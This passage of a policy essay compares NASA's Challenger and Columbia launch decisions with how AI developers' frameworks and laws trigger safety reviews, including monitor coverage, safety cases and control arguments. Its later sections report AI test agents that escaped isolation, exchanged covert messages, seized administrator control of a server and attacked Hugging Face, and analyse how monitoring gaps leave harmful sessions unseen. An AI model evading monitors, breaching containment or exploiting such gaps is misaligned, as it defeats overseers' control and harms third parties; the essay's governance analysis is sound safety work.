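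The managers had agreed on two grounds for launching: the first ring could tolerate three times the worst erosion yet seen, and the second would seal if the first didn't. But NASA had officially stopped counting on the second ring as a backup in 1982.

Lund later explained why he changed his mind: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol normally had to show that its motors were safe to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove that the seals would fail, and they didn't have the data to do so.

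The data were more informative than anyone on the call realised. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights, which showed that damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1 per cent. An analyst could have done this comparison in an afternoon, but nobody had done it before the call, and by then it was late in the evening.

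Kilminster's fax contained a safety evaluation, the judgement that the boosters were safe enough outside the conditions in which NASA had flown them. But Mulloy considered the matter settled at his own level because NASA's launch criteria set no limit on joint temperature, so in his view there was "no waiver required".

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to tell him that rough seas were keeping the recovery ships away and that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. He had to discuss this because the launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area. He didn't mention the O-rings. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

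### Foam and its labels

The Columbia accident began with the insulating foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank. Pieces of foam sometimes broke off during launch and hit the orbiter, which carried the crew, although NASA's specifications prohibited any shedding. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-carved block of foam near where the orbiter's nose was attached to the tank.

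NASA's response to lost foam depended on how managers labelled it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the definitions of the labels and describes what followed from each.

| Label | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| In-Flight Anomaly | A problem during a flight that NASA formally assigned to part of the programme | That part had to resolve it, or show that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch |
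| Action | A task with a due date | No need to finish it, or discuss it at the next readiness review, before launching |
| Out of family | Outside the expected range, or not seen before | After one flight in 1997, an investigation and design changes |
| In family | Seen before, analysed and understood | Managers used it as a reason to close anomalies |
| Accepted risk | A known threat that NASA can't eliminate and considers unlikely to recur | Flights continue |
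| Not a safety-of-flight issue | No threat to the vehicle or crew | Flights continue |

Even the strictest label had become weaker in practice. In 1992, NASA launched a shuttle before closing a foam anomaly from the previous flight. After the 1997 flight, it kept an anomaly open for nine missions while engineers tested changes to the foam. The engineers reduced the shedding to its earlier level, which NASA then called acceptable.

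On 7 October 2002, shuttle flight STS-112 lost a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches. The piece left a dent 3 inches deep in the foam on a ring connecting a booster to the tank. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as managers had done for every earlier bipod loss they knew about. This time, managers assigned the tank project an action to find the cause by 5 December, even though the next flight was due in November. They later moved the deadline past the planned end of Columbia's January flight.

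If the foam loss had been classified as a formal anomaly, somebody would have had to argue before the next launch that the foam was safe. Managers discussed the foam at the readiness review for the November flight, but they accepted a poor argument. Two slides stated that the ramp's design had not changed, which was false, and that the chance of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". NASA's safety office put the chance of no loss at 99 per cent, but it left out three of the known losses. The Board later found that the left ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten.

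The participants finally called the foam an accepted risk. It didn't meet NASA's definition, which required that a fault be unlikely to recur, because foam loss appeared on every tenth flight. The readiness documents for Columbia's flight didn't discuss the loss on STS-112, and the programme's rules didn't require them to, because the loss had been classified only as an action.

NASA's schedule also gave it a reason to prefer the easier label. It had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the Board believed the workforce. The schedule appeared to the Board to have influenced the decision on STS-112.

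### The requests for pictures of Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and a piece of the left bipod ramp hit its left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the orbiter in space.

Three requests for the pictures started through different channels. One was an email from Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer helping to lead the team assessing the damage. He asked a manager in his engineering department whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. Because he didn't send it through the chain of command for the flight, mission managers treated the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

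Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for pictures. She found no one who did, and on 22 January she ended the effort to get them without asking the engineers assessing the damage. A NASA liaison officer then reminded the Defense Department that such requests should come through official channels. Rocha wrote a strong objection but never sent it.

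The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the engineers needed pictures to assess the damage but first had to prove that the damage justified taking pictures. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof. Ham had looked again at the argument for flying after STS-112 and called it "lousy" in an email to her superior, but she did not reopen the question of whether foam was dangerous.

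NASA had handled an earlier strike differently. In 1988, after debris hit the orbiter Atlantis, mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, so pictures would have had to come from outside the orbiter. The Board thought a rescue or repair might have saved Columbia's crew if NASA had discovered the damage in time.

### How acceptance becomes evidence of safety

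With both the seals and the foam, NASA first accepted damage that the design did not allow. The first eroded O-ring came back from the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and managers did not discuss it at the next readiness review. To justify further flights, Thiokol calculated in 1984 that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and it had sealed a joint in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. This replaced the original limit of no erosion with one that left a margin of about 5 per cent.

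Later flights seemed to confirm that the new limit was safe, because every time a Shuttle returned with some erosion, staff could describe the damage as within their experience. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. He said NASA relaxed its standards because it "got away with it last time". Managers used the same reasoning about foam when they cited 112 flights without dangerous damage.

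A safe return is only weak evidence of safety when the dangerous event is rare. The left bipod ramp is known to have shed foam on six flights before Columbia's last one. If each foam loss had a one in seven chance of destroying the orbiter, the chance of surviving all six would still be (6/7)⁶, or about 40 per cent. The six safe returns were therefore compatible with a risk that no manager would knowingly have accepted.

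Finally, reports of familiar damage stopped reaching the people who might have objected. Marshall did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly reports about it. By the time an 18-page analysis of cold and erosion from early 1985 reached headquarters, it had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. NASA also had no process for updating a hazard analysis after an anomaly. It updated one only when a design changed or someone replaced a part, so a fault could keep recurring on unchanged equipment without prompting an update.

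### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found a repeated sequence in the history of the O-rings, with each round making the next one easier. A sign of danger appeared, staff officially acknowledged a higher risk, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew.

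In Vaughan's account, managers and engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures, which included waiving constraints. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. They and the engineers had come to see damaged seals as normal through years of small decisions that each looked reasonable. Such a problem is harder to fix than deliberate misconduct, because an organisation can't remove it by punishing people who break the rules.

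Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. He argued that Thiokol's engineers still saw a cold launch as abnormal and opposed it, but managers with more authority overruled them. The Commission's conclusion that Thiokol reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer" supports him on this point.

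Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before the teleconference than about the teleconference itself. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, and in July 1985 he wrote that the accepted position had been "to fly without fear of failure". By the night of the teleconference, however, the engineers had recognised the danger and still couldn't stop the launch. The Columbia investigators adopted Vaughan's term, but this is weaker support than it seems because she worked with them.

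Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If staff have stopped noticing a danger, NASA needs reviewers who haven't spent years working with it. If staff have noticed the danger and been overruled, NASA needs engineers whom a programme manager can't overrule.

### Engineers with authority over waivers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority made up of engineers outside the Shuttle programme, with their own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. They would own the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. With such an authority in place, the programme's managers alone could not have downgraded the foam loss on STS-112 from an anomaly to an action.

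NASA had set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer by 2005. It later gave the authority to engineers at its centres, who had a separate reporting line to the chief engineer. Both arrangements were internal to NASA, so neither involved approval by an outside regulator.

The reform's clearest early test came in June 2006, when NASA reviewed the flight STS-121. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam might still break off another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to fly anyway. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. The Shuttle returned safely, but that supports Griffin's decision no more than earlier safe returns supported flying with foam loss. The reform did change the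 process, because the objection reached Griffin and went into the record.

NASA was more cautious in early 2009, after a fragment broke off a hydrogen valve on the previous flight without causing harm. Managers postponed the next launch from February to March while engineers tested how much damage such a fragment could do, and at one long review they declined to approve the flight. After STS-112, NASA had flown twice without waiting for an answer to the same kind of question. But the delay doesn't show that the technical authority made NASA more cautious, because everyone at that review remembered the loss of Columbia, which could also explain the caution.

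The Shuttle's later safety record can't settle the question either. NASA lost two orbiters in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22 before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the risk had stayed at two losses per 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

Safety review can also lose its independence over time. The Commission found in 1986 that NASA's safety programme, which had been extensive and had included overlapping checks during the Moon landings, had since become ineffective.

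## What triggers formal review at AI developers

The leading AI developers each publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which severe risks they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. They also largely decide when the framework calls for a new review, much as NASA both wrote the Shuttle's flight limits and decided when to waive them. Since 2025, the European Union and California have added legal duties that build on these frameworks.

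Four kinds of event might justify a review: a model becomes more capable, the developer changes the model, the developer changes a safeguard around it, or an incident shows that something is wrong. Lawmakers and developers have written few triggers for changes to safeguards, but many for the other three.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's staff use a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. A second model, the monitor, reads every session and alerts someone if the agent does anything suspicious. One evening computing power runs short, and an engineer posts a chat message saying the monitor will read only half the sessions until more capacity arrives. The agent's abilities have not changed, and nothing has gone wrong.

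### The EU's "materially undermined" test

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The code requires each signatory to give the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* containing its risk assessment and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

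In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the new laws. The framework includes a test for updating these reports. If OpenAI has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", it will carry out a new risk assessment and then update the report as appropriate.

This test resembles DOE's rule on newly found gaps in safety analysis because both can apply even if nobody proposes a change. But a DOE contractor has to make its facility safe once it declares a possible gap, while this test requires only an assessment and perhaps a new report.

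OpenAI gives three examples of what could undermine its reasons: further training materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. The wording is broad enough to include a weakened safeguard, though OpenAI doesn't list one. If the developer in the example had justified using its agent by saying that the monitor reads every session, the engineer's message would have made that statement false. Someone would still have to connect the chat message with a report the engineer may never have read, and decide whether the change was material.

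A developer could make this judgment easier by deciding in advance which changes count as material. OpenAI says it records foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. If one of those conditions were "the monitor does not read every session", the engineer would not have to judge whether the change was material. OpenAI does not list its conditions in the framework.

The routine check is less likely to help. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Under that exception, a developer could halve its monitoring without updating the report.

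The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers the company's internal use of models only "in some cases", to address the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also:

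1. publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one;
2. publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
3. send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
4. report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

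None of these duties clearly applies to the engineer's message. The developer has not modified the model or the text of its framework. The summaries cover assessments the developer has made, so if nobody assesses the weaker monitoring, the developer has nothing new to summarise.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. One kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law therefore requires a report of such deception, but not of an employee turning the monitor down.

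SB 53 comes closer to covering the example because it requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This requirement covers the decision to start using the coding agent but not a later decision to watch it less closely.

The best legal argument against the engineer's message would be that it breached the developer's own framework. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as one. The message would be a breach if the framework promised to monitor every internal session, but the state would have a much harder case if the promise was for "appropriate" monitoring.

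From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. State prosecutors can also use older laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, alleging public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

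### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI manages the most serious risks mainly through its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is separate from its document on legal compliance. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

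A written threshold can still be disputed. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misalignment when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. The framework included long-range autonomy among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing advanced evaluations, so the trigger depended partly on an ability that the company did not yet have a mature way to measure.

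OpenAI is more lenient about some changed models. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold. This makes sense for a smaller copy of such a model, but is less convincing for fine-tuning, since OpenAI itself gives further training as an example of what can materially change a model's capabilities.

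By November 2026, OpenAI had added a review at each stage of a model's life, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to move to the next. A Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

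This is OpenAI's clearest trigger for reviewing safeguards, but the review happens when a model changes stage. The coding agent in the example has already reached internal deployment, so cutting back its monitor would not by itself trigger a review.

OpenAI has good reason to want monitoring to use less computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Reading only half the sessions would save about half of that. The post requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol, but it includes no procedure for relaxing the requirement.

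Developers sometimes have to weaken a safeguard to test a model properly, because refusals of dangerous requests may mask the model's capabilities. OpenAI said this was why the models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced cyber refusals. A capability threshold can therefore require a test that needs its own safety review.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if it had at least four times the effective computing power. The six-month limit was useful because a series of small improvements might otherwise never have seemed large enough to assess.

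Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. Zhu reports that version 3.0 removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally and separated its own promises from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of 2025 policies posted on the forum LessWrong, describes who reviewed serious decisions. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, corporate bodies such as three named councils would review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Zhu records a later revision that replaced the councils' names with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell who has to approve the response.

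DeepMind also removed a number from its capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold used to refer to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and now refers to acceleration from "historical rates". Engineers could try to measure a doubling, but they could disagree about what counts as substantial.

The table compares how well the laws and policies cover each kind of event.

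| Event | Main triggers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | Thresholds in all three companies' frameworks | Some thresholds are vague or hard to measure |
| Changed model | California's "substantially modified" test; EU Model Report updates | Developers decide how much change is enough |
| Changed safeguard | EU Model Report updates, if the change is material; OpenAI's reviews between stages | Little that clearly covers a reduction during internal use |
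| Incident | California's reporting duty; New York's from 2027; EU Model Report updates | The bar for a critical incident is high, and someone has to notice it |

The weaknesses in the last two rows are connected, because developers learn of many incidents from their safeguards. If the agent misbehaves in one session and the monitor reads half of all sessions, the monitor has an even chance of missing the event that should have led to a review.

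### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A developer that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 51 per cent, so developers could close much of the shortfall with methods already in use. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the best practices together would have earned 75 per cent.

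Several of the low scores were in areas that affect whether a trigger leads to action. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic documented a role similar to that of a dedicated executive risk officer.

The scores measure written commitments, not what the companies do. A developer might review every change to its monitors without having promised to, or might forget to do reviews it promised. The benchmark came from an earlier paper that shares three authors with the assessment, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently. A low score is still a problem for anyone trying to enforce a framework, because a regulator can only hold a developer to what it has written.

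### Changes that developers don't announce

A developer can also remove a trigger by revising its framework. Under California's law, it can change the framework first and publish the justification up to 30 days later, whereas a reactor owner has to evaluate a departure from its safety report before making it.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much an outsider could learn about such revisions from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu's collection contains 43 framework versions from 12 developers, plus nine companion documents. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

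For eight of the pairs, the developer had published an account of the revision. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, which fell into three groups:

| What the developer's account told a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something of this type had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

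Zhu calls a change "silent" under a strict standard if it falls into either of the bottom two rows, which gives the study's main figure of 64 per cent. When Anthropic moved to version 3.0, it explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard and 27 were missing from the account altogether. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for this one.

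Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments. Including those, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

The coding is the study's main limitation. A Claude model made the first pass using a written codebook, and Zhu then checked many of the entries individually. Claude models also did the repeat runs and provided the second opinions. Nobody besides Zhu coded the changes by hand, so agreement between coders mostly shows that language models can apply Zhu's codebook consistently.

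Judgements about what an account had revealed were particularly unstable. When Zhu re-examined disputed entries, 84 moved from silent to partly announced, equal to about a fifth of the 392 changes. The finding that most revised commitments became weaker is more dependable. Two other models recoded a sample of 50 entries and put the share that became weaker at 77 and 78 per cent, against 85 per cent in Zhu's coding of the same sample.

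The laws have not solved this problem. California requires a justification, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer could satisfy both with a line saying it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Readers could then see when a promise to monitor all sessions had become a promise to monitor some. The list wouldn't reveal the engineer's message, because the engineer changed the monitoring without changing the framework.

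### Keeping a safety case valid

A safety case could provide the missing trigger, because it must state what the developer is relying on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", so an argument that an agent is safe under full monitoring doesn't automatically apply if monitoring is halved.

According to Stelling and colleagues, AI safety cases typically use three kinds of argument: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (*inability*), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (*control*), and that the model is unlikely to try (*alignment*). Greater capability can undermine an inability argument, and further training might undermine any of the three. Removing a monitor can directly undermine a control argument, even though the model is the same.

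It is harder to get someone to reopen a safety case when its basis changes. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a partly automated method for this, based on work on self-driving cars. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case and keeps checking them against the current system. If an indicator crosses its limit, the developer has to revisit the claim and whatever depends on it.

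Suppose the safety case claims that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of harmful sessions. In tests it catches 95 per cent of those it reads, so the claim holds if it reads every session. If it reads only a random half, it catches 47.5 per cent of all harmful sessions, although its test score hasn't changed. An indicator based only on the test would not show the problem, but one that also measured coverage would show it on the first night, without the developer having to find or interpret the engineer's message.

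This approach works only for assumptions that someone has thought to measure. If the safety case took for granted that the person receiving alerts would be awake, no indicator would show that the company had cut its night shift. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the initial argument still has to be correct. A developer would also need something like DOE's discovery rule, so that an employee who noticed the change could reopen the safety case.

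A developer must also be required to update its safety case. One of Zhu's examples is a commitment on safety cases that was weakened from "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to break the system) to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### OpenAI's call for safety cases during training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts, which can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Because OpenAI wrote "continuing", the proposal would cover runs already under way as well as new ones.

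The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to isolate training from outside systems, monitor agents live and store their transcripts so that nobody can alter them. Developers would also need to do a safety analysis before testing the isolation system by having partly trained models attack it, since the test creates a risk of its own.

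Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. They would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

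Individual vetoes would make it harder for a single manager to overrule the safety staff, as happened to Thiokol's engineers before Challenger's last flight. But everyone with a veto would work for the company, and its research managers would still have a schedule to meet, unlike the independent engineers proposed after the loss of Columbia. Tying the managers' performance reviews to safety might offset some of the schedule pressure.

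The largest gap is that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. If the invented agent were still in training, halving its monitoring would contradict the safety case, and the change should go back to the managers. Staff are already using the agent, so the guidelines don't apply. OpenAI's stage reviews, which it described in November, cover the move between training and internal use but not changes made after that move.

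### Why developers prefer flexible triggers

Developers have reasonable arguments for leaving triggers open. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. Reactor engineers knew what their standby pumps were for when they wrote the safety report, but an AI developer that fixed its triggers two years ago might now be reviewing harmless changes and missing a risk it had not foreseen.

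Flexibility can also make a developer more cautious. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule that out. If the threshold had been a fixed test score, OpenAI might have classified the same model as below it.

Some developers' policies also let them consider what competitors have released. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, and DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' existing models. Each company can argue that holding back alone would lose it business without making the world much safer. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure risk relative to one another, all their standards could fall.

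Uncertainty about future capabilities is a better reason for flexibility in deciding the outcome of a review than in deciding whether to hold one. The NRC lets reactor owners use plenty of engineering judgement in an evaluation, but it requires an evaluation for any change that adversely affects a function described in the safety report. An AI developer could require a short written evaluation whenever someone reduces a monitor's coverage, and let the reviewer approve most requests. The developer could write that rule without predicting future capabilities.

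OpenAI has since proposed a firmer trigger, though it is also based on capability. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, so a developer would have to show that its monitoring worked when the model reached the limit. OpenAI has left open how to enforce the limits.

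## Applying the tests to AI developers' internal notes

The five-question test below adapts the older industries' criteria, by analogy, to AI developers' internal notes. None of the AI laws or company policies described so far applies those criteria to such notes. The test has no legal force, and ignoring it doesn't necessarily break any rule.

### Five questions

1. Does the note alter something that a published framework, a system card or a safety case relies on? (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.)
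2. Is the effect adverse?
3. Does the compensatory measure create new risks?
4. How long will the arrangement last, and what else is impaired?
5. Who accepts the risk?

The first two questions come from the US reactor rule. The reviewer compares the note with what the developer has written down, even if the system has been running differently for months. As in reactor screening, any loss of capability or reliability, however small, counts as adverse. If both answers are yes, the note needs a formal evaluation.

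This is stricter than the NRC's rule on changes, which does not cover defects the owner intends to repair. The NRC can rely on operability determinations and prompt repair for those defects, but no such duties clearly bind AI developers. DOE's approach, which can require evaluation of the defect itself, suits AI developers better.

A new risk under the third question can require an evaluation even if the original fault is trivial. The answers to the last two questions determine how soon the evaluation must happen and who must sign it.

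### An 8 per cent gap in monitoring

In an invented example, a developer is training a model by having thousands of agents write and run software, and a monitor reads their sessions. An engineer posts in the team's chat channel that the monitor is missing 8 per cent of agent sessions because of a logging fault. He says he will sample those sessions by hand while the run continues, and fix the fault after release.

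As in the earlier example, the safety case claims a catch rate of at least 90 per cent, and in tests the monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful sessions it reads. With 8 per cent unread, and harmful sessions spread evenly, the true figure is:

0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4 per cent

The claim is no longer true, so the answers to the first two questions are yes. The engineer could easily have missed this, because 8 per cent sounds small.

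Sampling by hand helps less than it seems to. If the agents run 5,000 sessions a day, 400 go unread. To get back to 90 per cent, the engineer would have to read about 137 of those a day and spot harm as well as the monitor does. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 23 hours. Reading 20 a day would raise the figure only to 87.8 per cent.

The unread sessions may also be more likely to be harmful. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents became more likely to probe their test environment the longer they worked. If the logging fault mostly affects long sessions, and the unread sessions include 40 per cent of the harmful ones, the monitor catches only 57 per cent of all harmful sessions.

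The sampling creates risks of its own. If the engineer copies the unread transcripts to a shared folder so that a colleague can help, and the agents can open that folder, they could find out which sessions nobody is watching. The sampling also leaves him less time for his usual work, which may include responding to the monitor's alerts.

Deferring the repair until "after release" sets no fixed date, and the release could slip. It also puts the repair after the decision that most depends on the monitor, because whoever approves the release will rely on evidence from a run with a gap in its monitoring. Only the engineer has accepted this arrangement. He may understand the logging better than anyone, but he has a deadline and no apparent authority to change the safety case.

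The note therefore needs a formal evaluation, though the run doesn't have to stop for it. Until someone repairs the logging, the developer could block any session the monitor can't read. That would stop 8 per cent of the work and make the safety case true again the same evening.

Changing one fact at a time can change the answer:

| Changed fact | Formal evaluation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safety case already assumes that a random 10 per cent of sessions go unread, and the missing ones are random | No | The analysis covers the gap |
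| The safety case claims only 80 per cent | Yes, but a short one may do | The monitor is still less reliable than described, though the claim holds |
| Sessions wait until the monitor can read them | No | The agents work more slowly, but nothing goes unread |
| The developer pauses the agents and repairs the logging first | No | The monitor works as described before the agents resume |
| The monitor has had the fault since the developer installed it | Yes, including past results | The safety case was never true |
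| The head of safety signs the note | Yes | She may have the authority, but nobody has done the assessment |
| A second note that week cuts the night shift that answers alerts | Yes, for both notes together | Catching a harmful session does little good if nobody responds |
| No document mentions the monitor | The first question has no answer | The developer first has to write down why the run is safe |

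### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Much more is publicly known about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff decided.

Before the tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". Switching off the classifiers was a routine part of testing, comparable to using a bypass switch under an approved procedure, but it left OpenAI relying heavily on isolating the agents from the internet and its other systems.

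Later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a lot. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses around its commercial models could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tasks. These results are the company's own, and some are preliminary. In an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also thought it likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't investigate this.

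Any sign that the isolation was failing therefore undermined OpenAI's main reason for thinking the tests were safe. Its staff saw such signs at least three times before the attack.

| Date | What staff knew | What they decided | What OpenAI's account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No decision reported | What the team wrote down and whom it told |
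| 27 June | Responders had traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using an internal software server to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop | Their reasons, the form of the advice and who accepted it |
| 5–7 July | Agents had gained administrator control of that server | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence |

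The advice of 27 June is the closest match in the public record to a shift order. It might have been a line in a ticket, a chat message or a remark on a call. OpenAI's timeline of key technical events doesn't include the advice or the restart of 7 July.

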